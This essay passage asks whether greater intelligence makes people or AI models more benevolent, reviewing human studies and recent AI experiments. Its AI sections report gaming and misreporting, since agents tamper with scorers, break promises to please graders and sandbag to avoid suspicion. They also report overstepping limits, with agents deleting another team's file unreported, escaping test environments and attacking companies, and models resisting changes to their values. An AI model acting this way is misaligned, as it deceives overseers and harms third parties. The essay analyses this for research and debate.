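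Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had an IQ of 167. Thompson treats him as a rare exception and blames the time he spent isolated in a hospital as a baby. That may be right, but if early care helps decide whether a brilliant child becomes kind or murderous, intelligence is not enough to make someone kind. Thompson adds that language models don't suffer as humans do, so they should escape this kind of damage. But they also don't have parents to comfort them, and that comfort may be part of what makes most gifted children kind.

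### Giving, voting and crime

Studies of adults are much larger. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) linked the intelligence test scores of 1.2 million Swedes, nearly all men, at military enlistment to official records of their later behavior. Those who scored one standard deviation higher, or about 15 IQ points, were 41 percent more likely to have given to charity, 30 percent more likely to have voted and 14 percent more likely to have an environmentally friendly car.

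To allow for family background, Elinder and Erixson also compared twins with each other, using 5,890 pairs. The difference in giving fell to 26 percent, and the difference in voting fell to 11 percent. Turnout in the election they studied, for the European Parliament in 2009, was 45.5 percent. A 30 percent increase would raise it to about 59 percent, and an 11 percent increase would raise it to about 51 percent. Schooling explained part of the link between intelligence and good conduct, but income did not, according to PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*.

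This is good evidence that intelligence is correlated with some kinds of public spirit, at least in Sweden. But a man counted as a giver if he gave a listed charity 200 kronor, about $20, once in four years. Elinder and Erixson don't claim that the three behaviours are mainly prosocial, and none of the behaviours shows how a man treats people he could harm without consequences for himself.

Laboratory games come closer to that situation. In the dictator game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give a stranger, who can't reward or punish the choice. Elinder and Erixson list nine earlier studies that used this game or similar ones. More intelligent players gave less in four of them and more in three, and intelligence made no difference in the other two.

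Researchers have also linked lower intelligence to crime, but criminal records leave out people who do harm legally and offenders clever enough to avoid arrest. The threat of prison gives selfish people who think ahead a reason to obey the law, so a clean record may reflect prudence rather than kindness.

There is also evidence against Thompson's view that more intelligent people care more about morality. In two studies with a total of 1,320 people, reported in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, Zakharin and Bates (2025) found that people with higher cognitive ability endorsed all the measured moral values less strongly. They may still behave as well as anyone else, since people can act on principles they hold only mildly, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence deepens moral feeling.

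### Cooperation between equals

Intelligence has a clearer effect on cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game discussed earlier. Jones (2008), in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?*, combined 36 experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each additional 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the college admissions test. Jones compared universities rather than individuals, so other differences between the universities, such as wealth, could explain some of this.

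Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested the effect directly in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2019). They gave students at a British university a test of abstract reasoning, divided them into a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring group without telling them why, and had the members of each group play one another for money. If both players cooperated, each got 48 units. If only one cooperated, that player got 12 and the other got 50. If neither cooperated, each got 25. After every round there was a 75 percent chance that the same pair would play another round.

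Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. The higher-scoring group then learned to cooperate 80 to 90 percent of the time, while the lower-scoring group stayed at about 40 percent. Proto and colleagues traced much of the gap to lapses in which players, more often in the lower-scoring group, broke off a profitable partnership to gain two units, then lost far more when their partners retaliated. The higher-scoring players were, if anything, quicker to punish a partner who defected.

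The higher-scoring players seem to have had no kinder motives than the others. When Proto and colleagues asked the players whether they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice, the two groups gave similar answers. When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50 percent, the higher-scoring players also cooperated much less, and in all but one session the two groups behaved alike. Yet a player who cooperated with a cooperative partner would still have given up only two units and saved the partner 36. Fear that the partner would defect may explain some of this, but the players evidently cooperated mostly when they expected to gain by it.

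A 2025 replication, *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games*, confirmed the main results of a follow-up by the same team. More intelligent players made fewer mistakes and were more likely to return cooperation, but they were no more likely to cooperate in the first round, before they knew anything about their partner.

One finding does favour the believers. When Proto and colleagues mixed more and less intelligent players, cooperation rose over time, and the less intelligent players eventually earned about as much as the others. Nobody used superior intelligence to take a larger share. But these players had equal power to hurt each other, and they didn't know who was more intelligent.

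In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues tested what happens when players know each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, because more intelligent players trusted partners of lower ability less. In another game, both players gained by agreeing on one of two outcomes, but each preferred a different one. When the two outcomes were nearly equal in value, the more intelligent players tried to force the one they preferred. A superintelligence would likewise know that it was more intelligent than the people it dealt with.

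### Professors of ethics

Thinking carefully about ethics may make people better even if general intelligence does not, in which case professional ethicists should behave better than other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, combined 17 comparisons between the two groups and found that ethicists fell short of the standard in 20.8 percent of cases and other philosophers in 21.1 percent. They sent professors emails that appeared to come from students, counted the cups that audiences left behind at conferences, and checked who had voted or paid conference fees. Ethicists answered 62 percent of the emails and other philosophers answered 59 percent. Among philosophy books off the shelf in major libraries, 8.5 percent of those on ethics were missing or more than a year overdue, compared with 5.7 percent of the rest.

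Most of these standards concern small matters, and someone who is careless with cups can still be brave in a crisis. A survey comparing professors' moral opinions with their behavior is more revealing. Sixty percent of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat the meat of mammals regularly, compared with 19 percent of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45 percent of professors outside philosophy, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists in German-speaking countries did report eating less meat than their colleagues, so moral reflection may sometimes change habits.

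In *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011) considered the possibility that ethicists discover moral truths but don't act on them. A superintelligence like this would be excellent at moral philosophy, but that would not make it any safer. Socrates could reply that the professors lack real knowledge, since anyone who truly knew that eating meat was wrong would stop eating it. Ethicists may also have no more access to moral truth than anyone else, in which case we can learn little from their behaviour about how moral knowledge would affect conduct.

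### Pinker's moral Flynn effect

Steven Pinker, whose figures on declining violence Kurzweil cited, applied the idea to history in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Average IQ scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Pinker suggested that this rise was accompanied by a "moral Flynn effect", in which people who became better at abstract reasoning also became better at looking beyond their own point of view, and found it harder to justify cruelty towards other races, women, children and animals. He cited Jones's results and a study of trainee truck drivers in which the more intelligent ones were more likely to respond in kind to both cooperation and betrayal.

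Nassim Taleb and the statistician Pasquale Cirillo argued that enormous wars are so rare that several decades without one are weak evidence of a lasting decline in violence. The timing also fits poorly with Pinker's explanation. Murder rates in western Europe had been falling for centuries before the rise in IQ scores that Flynn measured, and violent crime in the United States increased sharply between the 1960s and the early 1990s while scores kept rising. Better reasoning could still have been one of several causes of the decline, which is all Pinker claimed.

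Pinker also attached conditions to the claim. He argued that reason favours peace among beings who care about their own wellbeing and live with others able to affect it. A superintelligence with no equals would not meet the second condition. Pinker thinks fears of AI are overblown, but not because he expects intelligence to produce kindness. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), he wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

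### From people to machines

Many people infer that greater intelligence makes someone more moral, an inference Pinker avoids. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* In one, they defined intelligence as only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, and described a breakthrough that made either an AI or a man called Tom far more intelligent. Participants expected both to become more motivated to help others, avoid harm and be fair. The expected change was nearly twice as large for the AI (1.07 standard deviations) as for Tom (0.56).

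Evidence about humans gives less reason to expect benevolence from a superintelligent AI than from an intelligent person, and even among people the connections between intelligence and traits linked to goodness can be weak. Intelligence has a correlation of only about 0.19 with accuracy in reading other people's feelings and intentions, a skill that is as useful for defrauding people as for caring for them. At that correlation, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would be the better reader of others about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

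Some of the connection also depends on people's circumstances. *Intelligence makes people more trusting*, a PsyPost article, describes a study in which people with higher ability trusted others more, but the link was only about half as strong among those who had grown up disadvantaged. *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial according to large meta analysis* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that, across more than 1,100 results, people of higher social class were slightly more generous and cooperative. If comfortable homes and good schools raise both test scores and generosity, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other. Making a machine more intelligent would not give it those advantages, so it might not become more generous.

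Where intelligence does make people kinder, the effect may depend on their feelings for others. PsyPost's *Smarter individuals engage in more prosocial behavior in daily life study finds* describes survey evidence that concern for others and the ability to take their perspective partly explain the link. Brain damage can leave people intelligent but without this concern. *Intelligence and Moral Development* cites patients who had injured the front of the brain before they were 16 months old. They grew up with normal intelligence but stole, behaved with sexual aggression and didn't respond to punishment. A believer could answer that people who learn nothing from punishment lack practical intelligence, whatever their test scores. But the patients still reasoned well enough to score normally on the tests that Thompson relies on.

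The inference also extends a trend far beyond the people in whom researchers have measured it. Even the most intelligent people in these studies had human bodies, needed other people, and could go to prison. A superintelligence might differ in all three respects, and the results from games suggest that the last two matter a great deal.

Even a strong link between intelligence and kindness in humans would not show that a machine without human feelings would acquire them by becoming more intelligent. Suppose the correlation were 0.8 and intelligence caused the kindness. The more intelligent of two random people would then be the kinder one about 80 percent of the time, which would refute the idea that intelligence makes people cold. It would also give some reason for optimism about a machine that already shared human feelings, since greater intelligence would probably help it to see who needed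 its help. But even among such machines, one exception could be disastrous if nobody could stop it. Kaczynski killed three people, but the FBI could still arrest him once his brother had recognised his writing.

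## Do more capable AI models behave better?

Evidence about people is an indirect guide to machines, but researchers can now test machines directly. Companies have released many AI models, most of them more capable than the ones before. If intelligence brings goodness, the later models should behave better even without extra training in good behaviour.

### What a model picks up from human writing

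The best reason to expect more capable models to behave better comes from how they are trained. Developers first train a language model to predict an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pretraining. To predict how a widow will answer a letter of condolence, or how a jury will respond to a confession, the model has to learn what people care about. The developers then train it to act as a helpful and honest assistant, which is easier because human writing already contains many such characters.

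A stronger model should do better at both stages. Suppose you ask an AI agent, a model that can take actions on a computer, to free up space on a disk that several teams share. A weak model might delete another team's work because it doesn't realise anyone needs it, while a strong one would realise this without being told. Many of the disasters in older writing about AI, such as the story of the dopamine drip, begin with an instruction taken too literally. A model that understands people better should make fewer mistakes of this kind.

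The main objection concerns reinforcement learning, which developers increasingly use after pretraining to reward a model for results, such as code that passes a test. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026) that rewarding results will eventually produce a ruthless artificial superintelligence, or ASI. He accepts that a model that imitates humans is not ruthless by default, because most humans aren't. But he thinks an AI has only two practical ways to do something impressive. It can copy skilled people, or it can search for whatever actions lead to the desired result. A system that searches this way treats a rule as another obstacle, so "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain them, and Byrnes says nobody knows how to give a machine an equivalent.

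In the discussion below the post, Byrnes asks readers to imagine millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years and given the task of inventing one new science after another, as humanity has done since the Ice Age. The models would have no human writing about these sciences to imitate, so he argues that some measure of success would have to determine which of their new ideas to keep. As the models learned more from that measure, the influence of human writing would fade.

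A more hopeful commenter on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* suggested that developers could keep training the models in good character along the way, and put the chance of this working above 50 percent, though with less confidence for a superintelligence. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which everyone who had ever written "I'm going to be honest" had gone on to lie. Training a model to describe itself as honest would then make it a liar. Character training therefore depends on what the model learned from human writing, and it should work less well the further the model moves away from that writing.

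Another reply is that people also learn from results without becoming ruthless. They set goals that fit their values, and they often notice when success has damaged something they care about. A restaurant owner who doubles her profits by underpaying the cooks may feel ashamed and raise their wages. Human scientists did in effect what the models in the box are supposed to do, and they remained about as decent as other people. But every human generation is born with the same social instincts, however ruthless its parents became. A model's decent habits aren't renewed in this way, because they are stored in the same network that further training changes.

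Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from a kind of AI other than language models. His argument would still apply to language models if developers trained them to go far beyond human examples by rewarding results. Several experiments show how such training has affected models so far.

### Models that think longer and give less

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One of their tests was a public goods game with four players. Each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four. Contributing always costs a player 50 points, because only a quarter of the doubled 200 comes back. But if all four contribute, each ends up with 200, and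 if nobody does, each stays at 100.

The table shows how often each model contributed in 100 trials.

| Developer | Ordinary model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 96 | o1: 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3: 23 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 99 | The same model with extended thinking: 93 |

More thinking reduced giving even within a single model. GPT-4o's contribution rate fell from 96 percent to 33 percent when Li and Shirado made it work through 15 steps before deciding. The reasoning model o1 was also less willing than GPT-4o to pay to punish a player who had treated someone else unfairly. It did so in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o.

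In repeated games, groups of four GPT-4o players earned an average of 3,932 points over ten rounds, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but the more o1 players a group had, the less everyone earned. By contrast, the more intelligent students in the experiments by Proto and colleagues learned to cooperate.

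These results refute the idea that more reasoning always makes a model more generous. They are weaker evidence that reasoning makes models greedy, because a model trained to find correct answers may treat the game as an exam question, and game theory textbooks teach that a selfish player should keep the money in a game played once. In one trial, the steps that GPT-4o wrote for itself included ensuring its own self-interest, although it could as easily have aimed for the best result for the group. A model's developer also seems to matter more than whether it reasons. Claude contributed 93 times out of 100 with extended thinking, while DeepSeek's V3 contributed only 23 times without it.

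### Preferences that become more consistent

The best evidence that larger models have different values comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They described 500 possible events to 23 models, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked each model again and again which of two events it would prefer. To see whether the answers fitted together, they assumed that a model values each event x at an average of μₓ, with some random variation σₓ² from one question to the next. The chance that it prefers x to y is then:

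P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a difference in value into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should prefer x about 84 percent of the time. A model's preferences are more coherent the better one set of values predicts all its choices.

Models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, had more coherent preferences. The largest models almost never preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Their values were also more alike. Someone who believes in moral truth might say these models were converging on it.

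The models' values make this hard to believe. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up roughly ten American lives to save one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues think the models' values converge because their developers train them on much the same writing. If so, the models would share the mistakes in that writing as well as its truths.

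More capable models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by coercion, which supports the optimists, though a few capable models were exceptions. But the researchers were asking about hypothetical events, and a model can choose the decent answer without acting on it. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed later, which fits Bostrom's prediction that an agent would want to keep its goals. This would protect good values, but it could also make it harder for developers to correct a model that valued one Japanese life above ten American lives.

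### How further training changes a model

A small amount of training can undo much of a model's good behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected questions on unrelated subjects about 20 percent of the time, sometimes saying that AIs should enslave humans. When the users in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security, training on the same code did not have this effect.

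The model apparently learned what sort of character would secretly sabotage a customer, then behaved like that character in other ways. This partly supports the argument from training, because a model's traits seem to be linked as they are in the people described in its training text, and good traits may spread in the same way. But the model had learned its decency from a vast amount of writing and lost much of that decency after 6,000 examples, while it could still write code and argue fluently.

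Those researchers set out to teach their model something harmful. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that ordinary training for ability can also have bad effects. They asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers want or to get high scores from the automatic process that grades its answers. These two aims usually lead to the same behavior, so the team looked for a way to tell them apart.

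The researchers used versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, saved at different points during a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leaders wanted the task finished. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor to be honest. The table shows how often they broke it.

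| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader changed the early version's behaviour by 16 percentage points and the late version's by 78. This is close to what Byrnes predicted, since the late version kept its promises mainly when it expected a reward for doing so. It sometimes broke a promise even after noting the conflict in its written reasoning.

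The last column shows that, among the copies that expected a reward for honesty, the later version broke its promise less often than the earlier one. A company that ran only this test would wrongly conclude that training had made its model more honest.

Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied from test to test. When they set users' wishes against those of OpenAI's leaders, with no grader involved, the model's preferences changed much less during training. They also found that an open model, gpt-oss-120b, shifted more towards the grader's supposed wishes after other researchers had trained it to cheat on tests. Its average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

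### Cheating by the newest models

The versions of o3 in that experiment had no safety training, unlike the models companies sell. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, lists cheating rates for 20 recent models. Its researchers gave agents 25 ordinary work scenarios and counted how often they cheated, for example by tampering with the program that scored them. The table gives nine of the results, some taken from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

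| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One agent had to free up space in file storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

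Believers can cite these figures, because newer models often cheated less than older ones from the same company. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, so the two differ in more than age. The estimates are also rough. According to Faisal, the true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 percent.

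The gaps between companies are even larger. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. They also make some of the most capable models, so their low rates could come from ability, better safety training or both. Musk wanted his company's AI to be "truth-seeking", but it fooled its scorer in half of its runs, which an AI that cared about the truth would not do.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, compares cheating with ability more directly. Researchers gave models hacking tasks inside a simulated network and counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or attacked anything outside the task. Every model cheated sometimes, and more capable models did not clearly cheat more or less often. The researchers concluded that a developer's training methods, including safety training, strongly affect how often a model cheats.

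The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports results from 475 runs of each of three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1 percent of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 percent. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 9.1 percent of the time. These are minimum figures, since the automatic monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

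AISI also found that some models' written reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the models then took the action. A model that produces such reasoning can already recognize the moral problem, so teaching it more ethics might not help. Schwitzgebel and Rust similarly found that some ethics professors disapproved of eating meat but ate it anyway. Other models described their cheating as acceptable when the researchers asked about it afterwards. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules, and greater ability could prevent that kind of cheating.

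Understanding people can also help a model hide what it has done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from the system card for Claude Mythos, Anthropic's safety report on the model. The model obtained the correct answers without permission, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". This required predicting how a human reviewer would react, an ability that the argument from training counts in its own favour.

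An AI model's behavior also depends on how the models around it behave. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent copied it, and most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The effect carried over to new problems, where 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had not seen one.

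### When the tests reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a closed test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Faisal. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agents had also broken into companies from test environments that were supposed to be secure.

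Anthropic examined four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Its staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but judged their behaviour misaligned because they had dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker describes a separate British evaluation in which agents from both companies took unauthorised actions online.

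None of the models in Anthropic's four cases seems to have been trying to hurt anyone. They did harm because they were very good at their tasks and gave too little weight to what else they might affect. A weaker model with the same disregard could not have broken in. More capable models can therefore do more harm with each lapse, even if they lapse less often, and people also give them more work. If a company's agents cheat in 14.1 percent of 10,000 tasks, they cheat 1,410 times. A better model that cheats in only 4.1 percent of 100,000 tasks cheats 4,100 times.

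### Separating ability from safety training

Comparisons between released models can't settle whether ability improves conduct, because developers usually train their strongest models hardest to behave well. They have more to fear from them, and more customers to lose. Suppose that without safety training a weak model would cheat in 20 percent of runs and a strong one in 40 percent, and that each round of safety training halves the rate. If the company gives the weak model one round and the strong model four, their rates will be:

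Weak model: 20% × ½ = 10%

Strong model: 40% × (½)⁴ = 2.5%

Customers would see that the strong model cheats a quarter as often as the weak one and might conclude that intelligence had made it honest, even though greater ability doubled the tendency to cheat in this example. The numbers are invented, and greater ability could actually improve behavior. It might do so directly, or it might make safety training work better by helping the model understand what its developers want.

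An experiment could distinguish these possibilities. Researchers would train a series of increasingly capable models on the same kinds of text. They would make three copies of each model and give one no safety training, another a fixed amount and the third several times as much. They would then test all the copies in situations where behaving well meant failing at the task. If intelligence tends to bring goodness, more capable models should misbehave less even without safety training. If they misbehave less only with safety training, and the same training reduces misconduct more in more capable models, then intelligence makes goodness easier to teach but doesn't produce it by itself.

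The o3 study comes close to this design, because none of its versions had safety training and the later ones had more capability training. Its result counts against the benevolence claim, since the more capable versions gave more weight to the grader and no more to their promise. But the study followed a single training run at one company, and the later versions had also spent longer being rewarded for results, so the rewards may have caused the change rather than the greater capability. To find out, researchers would also have to make some models more capable in another way, such as training them on more human writing, and compare them with equally capable models that had learned from rewards.

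The tests would need care, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues told models what the grader preferred, some treated the instruction as a trap and conspicuously sided with the user. The researchers therefore taught their models about the grader through training documents, so that no instruction in the test would reveal that it was a test.

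## Why the belief appeals to technologists

Many able people have believed that intelligence produces goodness by itself, though studies of people and tests of AI models give the idea little support. Technologists seem especially drawn to it. Critics have attributed this to the believers' self-image, religious inheritance, politics and financial interests, and to the way people enter and leave the field. More than one of these explanations could be right.

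### Giving intelligence the credit

In *My Childhood Death Spiral*, Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how he came to hold the belief. As a boy, he decided that anyone who played down intelligence did not understand it, because his own had affected every part of his life. When someone told him that intelligence had nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He had worked out his own ethical code by reasoning, and he thought morality obviously took brains, since nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee. He concluded that a superintelligence would have "supermorality".

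The example of the chimpanzee is a good reason to think that some moral reasoning requires intelligence. But it doesn't follow that intelligence is enough, just as steady hands aren't enough to make someone a surgeon, though surgeons need them.

If Yudkowsky's memory is right, someone can overrate intelligence without boasting about their own. He says he tried hard not to be vain and made a point of calling himself stupid too. He wanted to raise everyone's intelligence because he thought the strong had a duty to make others equally strong. Yet he came to think that the speed of light would be no barrier to a superintelligence. He now says he was in a "happy death spiral", in which admiring something makes each further good claim about it easier to believe.

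Psychologists call a similar error the halo effect. In 1920 Edward Thorndike reported that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on unrelated ones. Their ratings of physique correlated at 0.31 with their ratings of intelligence and at 0.28 with their ratings of character. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed students one of two filmed interviews with the same teacher, who was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version found his looks, mannerisms and accent more appealing, and did not think that their liking for him had influenced these judgments. If intelligence has the same effect as warmth, people who admire a machine's intelligence could come to think it kind and sincerely deny that their admiration had influenced them.

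Research on the "true self" suggests another reason people may hold the belief. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe reported in 2014 that people tend to see whatever they consider morally good in someone as who that person really is. People who think this way would say that a neglectful father who becomes devoted has discovered his true self, and that one who changes the other way has lost it. They might also expect a mind without anger, tiredness or prejudice to be good, because they think goodness is what remains. Hall's hopes for machines without our animal inheritance resemble this reasoning. But the experiments concerned judgments about people, so applying the findings to machines is a guess.

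Myers and Everett provide more direct evidence, since their participants expected an AI to become more moral as it became more intelligent. Their result also complicates the explanation from self-image. If people with no stake in technology make the same inference, technologists may not be making it out of pride in their own intelligence. Technologists might still make it more readily because they value intelligence more, but only a study comparing the two groups could establish this.

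### Salvation by machine

Other writers trace the belief to Christianity. In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that Europeans in the early Middle Ages began to see the practical arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam lost in the Fall. He followed this idea from the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena through Francis Bacon to the engineers of spaceflight and artificial intelligence. Noble wanted to explain why engineers so often expect immortality and perfection from their machines, most of which only save labour.

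In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared Moravec and Kurzweil to ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers. Those writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world and expected God to replace it with a perfect one, where the faithful would live in purified bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil expected machines to bring about a new world in which human minds would leave their weak and mortal bodies behind. Geraci also argued that such promises win prestige and funding for AI research.

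The belief does resemble religion, and some believers embrace the resemblance. Kurzweil writes that evolution moves towards God. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, transhumanists see the growth of intelligence as "a universal telos of existence", the purpose towards which everything develops. The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church devoted to AI. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he closed it in 2021 and gave its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund, then relaunched it in 2023, saying a "couple thousand people" were joining him.

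Resemblance is weak evidence of inheritance, however, because people who fear death could imagine similar rescues without borrowing them from each other. Many of Noble's examples also come from centuries when Europeans discussed almost everything in Christian terms, so an inventor's pious preface may be little evidence of why he invented anything. The explanation is even weaker for the belief in benevolence. An apocalypse includes a judgment and a hell, so someone steeped in the tradition could as easily expect a malevolent superintelligence as a benevolent one. Moravec, one of Geraci's main examples, thought that some superintelligences would eat slower minds.

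Heise's *The Sacred Cyborg* also compares artificial intelligence to the Christian Apocalypse because enthusiasts keep postponing its arrival. This comparison has become less convincing as AI has done more of what enthusiasts predicted.

Believers have long had to answer the charge that their belief is a religion. In 2007, on the blog of the critic Dale Carrico, a commenter calling himself "Utilitarian" admitted that some of the motives behind religion and behind hopes for a technological Singularity were similar. But he wrote that the same is true of environmentalism and socialism, and that people take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for similar reasons. The comparison is good because both groups of patients want to get well, but only antibiotics kill bacteria. Another commenter replied that nobody inside a cult would examine its ideas impartially. "Utilitarian" answered that he could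 not identify a single guru, since the leading figures criticised one another's ideas.

### Trusting what nobody controls

The best-known political explanation is Barbrook and Cameron's *The Californian Ideology* (1995). It described an alliance of West Coast writers, hackers, capitalists and artists who combined the hippies' love of freedom with the entrepreneurs' love of markets. They shared a "profound faith in the emancipatory potential" of information technology. Those on the left expected computer networks to replace big companies with a gift economy, and those on the right expected the networks to free markets from the state. According to Barbrook and Cameron, the executive editor of *Wired* regarded the invisible hand of the market and the blind forces of evolution as the same thing, a view on which government interference only makes matters worse.

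Someone with this outlook already expects good results from systems that nobody directs, and could easily come to expect them from a machine that chooses its own goals. The young Yudkowsky's advice to leave those goals alone resembles advice to leave markets alone. But Barbrook and Cameron were writing about the internet, and they mentioned the Extropians only as a "cult" that European artists and academics admired.

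In *The Extropian Creed*, Goertzel (2000) described the Extropians as a group that wanted to advance every kind of technology as fast as possible and to get rid of governments. Their politics did not determine their views on superintelligence, however, since More and den Otter both thought that a superintelligence might turn against us.

Silicon Valley's boosters dismissed Barbrook and Cameron's essay as the work of "looney lefties", according to the publisher's summary of the pair's *The Internet Revolution*. This dismissal also explains a belief by the kind of person who holds it, and it does not answer the essay's claims about technology.

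In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave a broader and harsher account. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and the rationalist community that Yudkowsky founded. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, says they drew on the movements' own texts, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics. They argued that twentieth-century eugenicists first developed transhumanism, and that the movements inherited a preoccupation with IQ. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, adds that the eugenicists' racism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build human-level AI.

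This history might help to explain the belief that superintelligence will be benevolent. People who rank humans by intelligence, and think the most intelligent are better in other ways too, could easily expect a superintelligence to behave best. But Gebru and Torres call the hope of an AI utopia and the fear of an AI apocalypse "two sides of the same coin", so their account explains fear of superintelligence as much as trust in it.

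Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that the label “TESCREAL” groups opponents together. Gebru and Torres apply it to both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research indefinitely, and Andreessen, who thinks that delay would lead to deaths. Brennan grants that the two share assumptions, for example that human minds are not unique and that AI will do much to determine the future. Republicans and Democrats would likewise look much the same to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and free speech. The concession is fair, but the shared assumptions only make superintelligence seem possible and important. They don't settle whether it would be good, which is what Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about.

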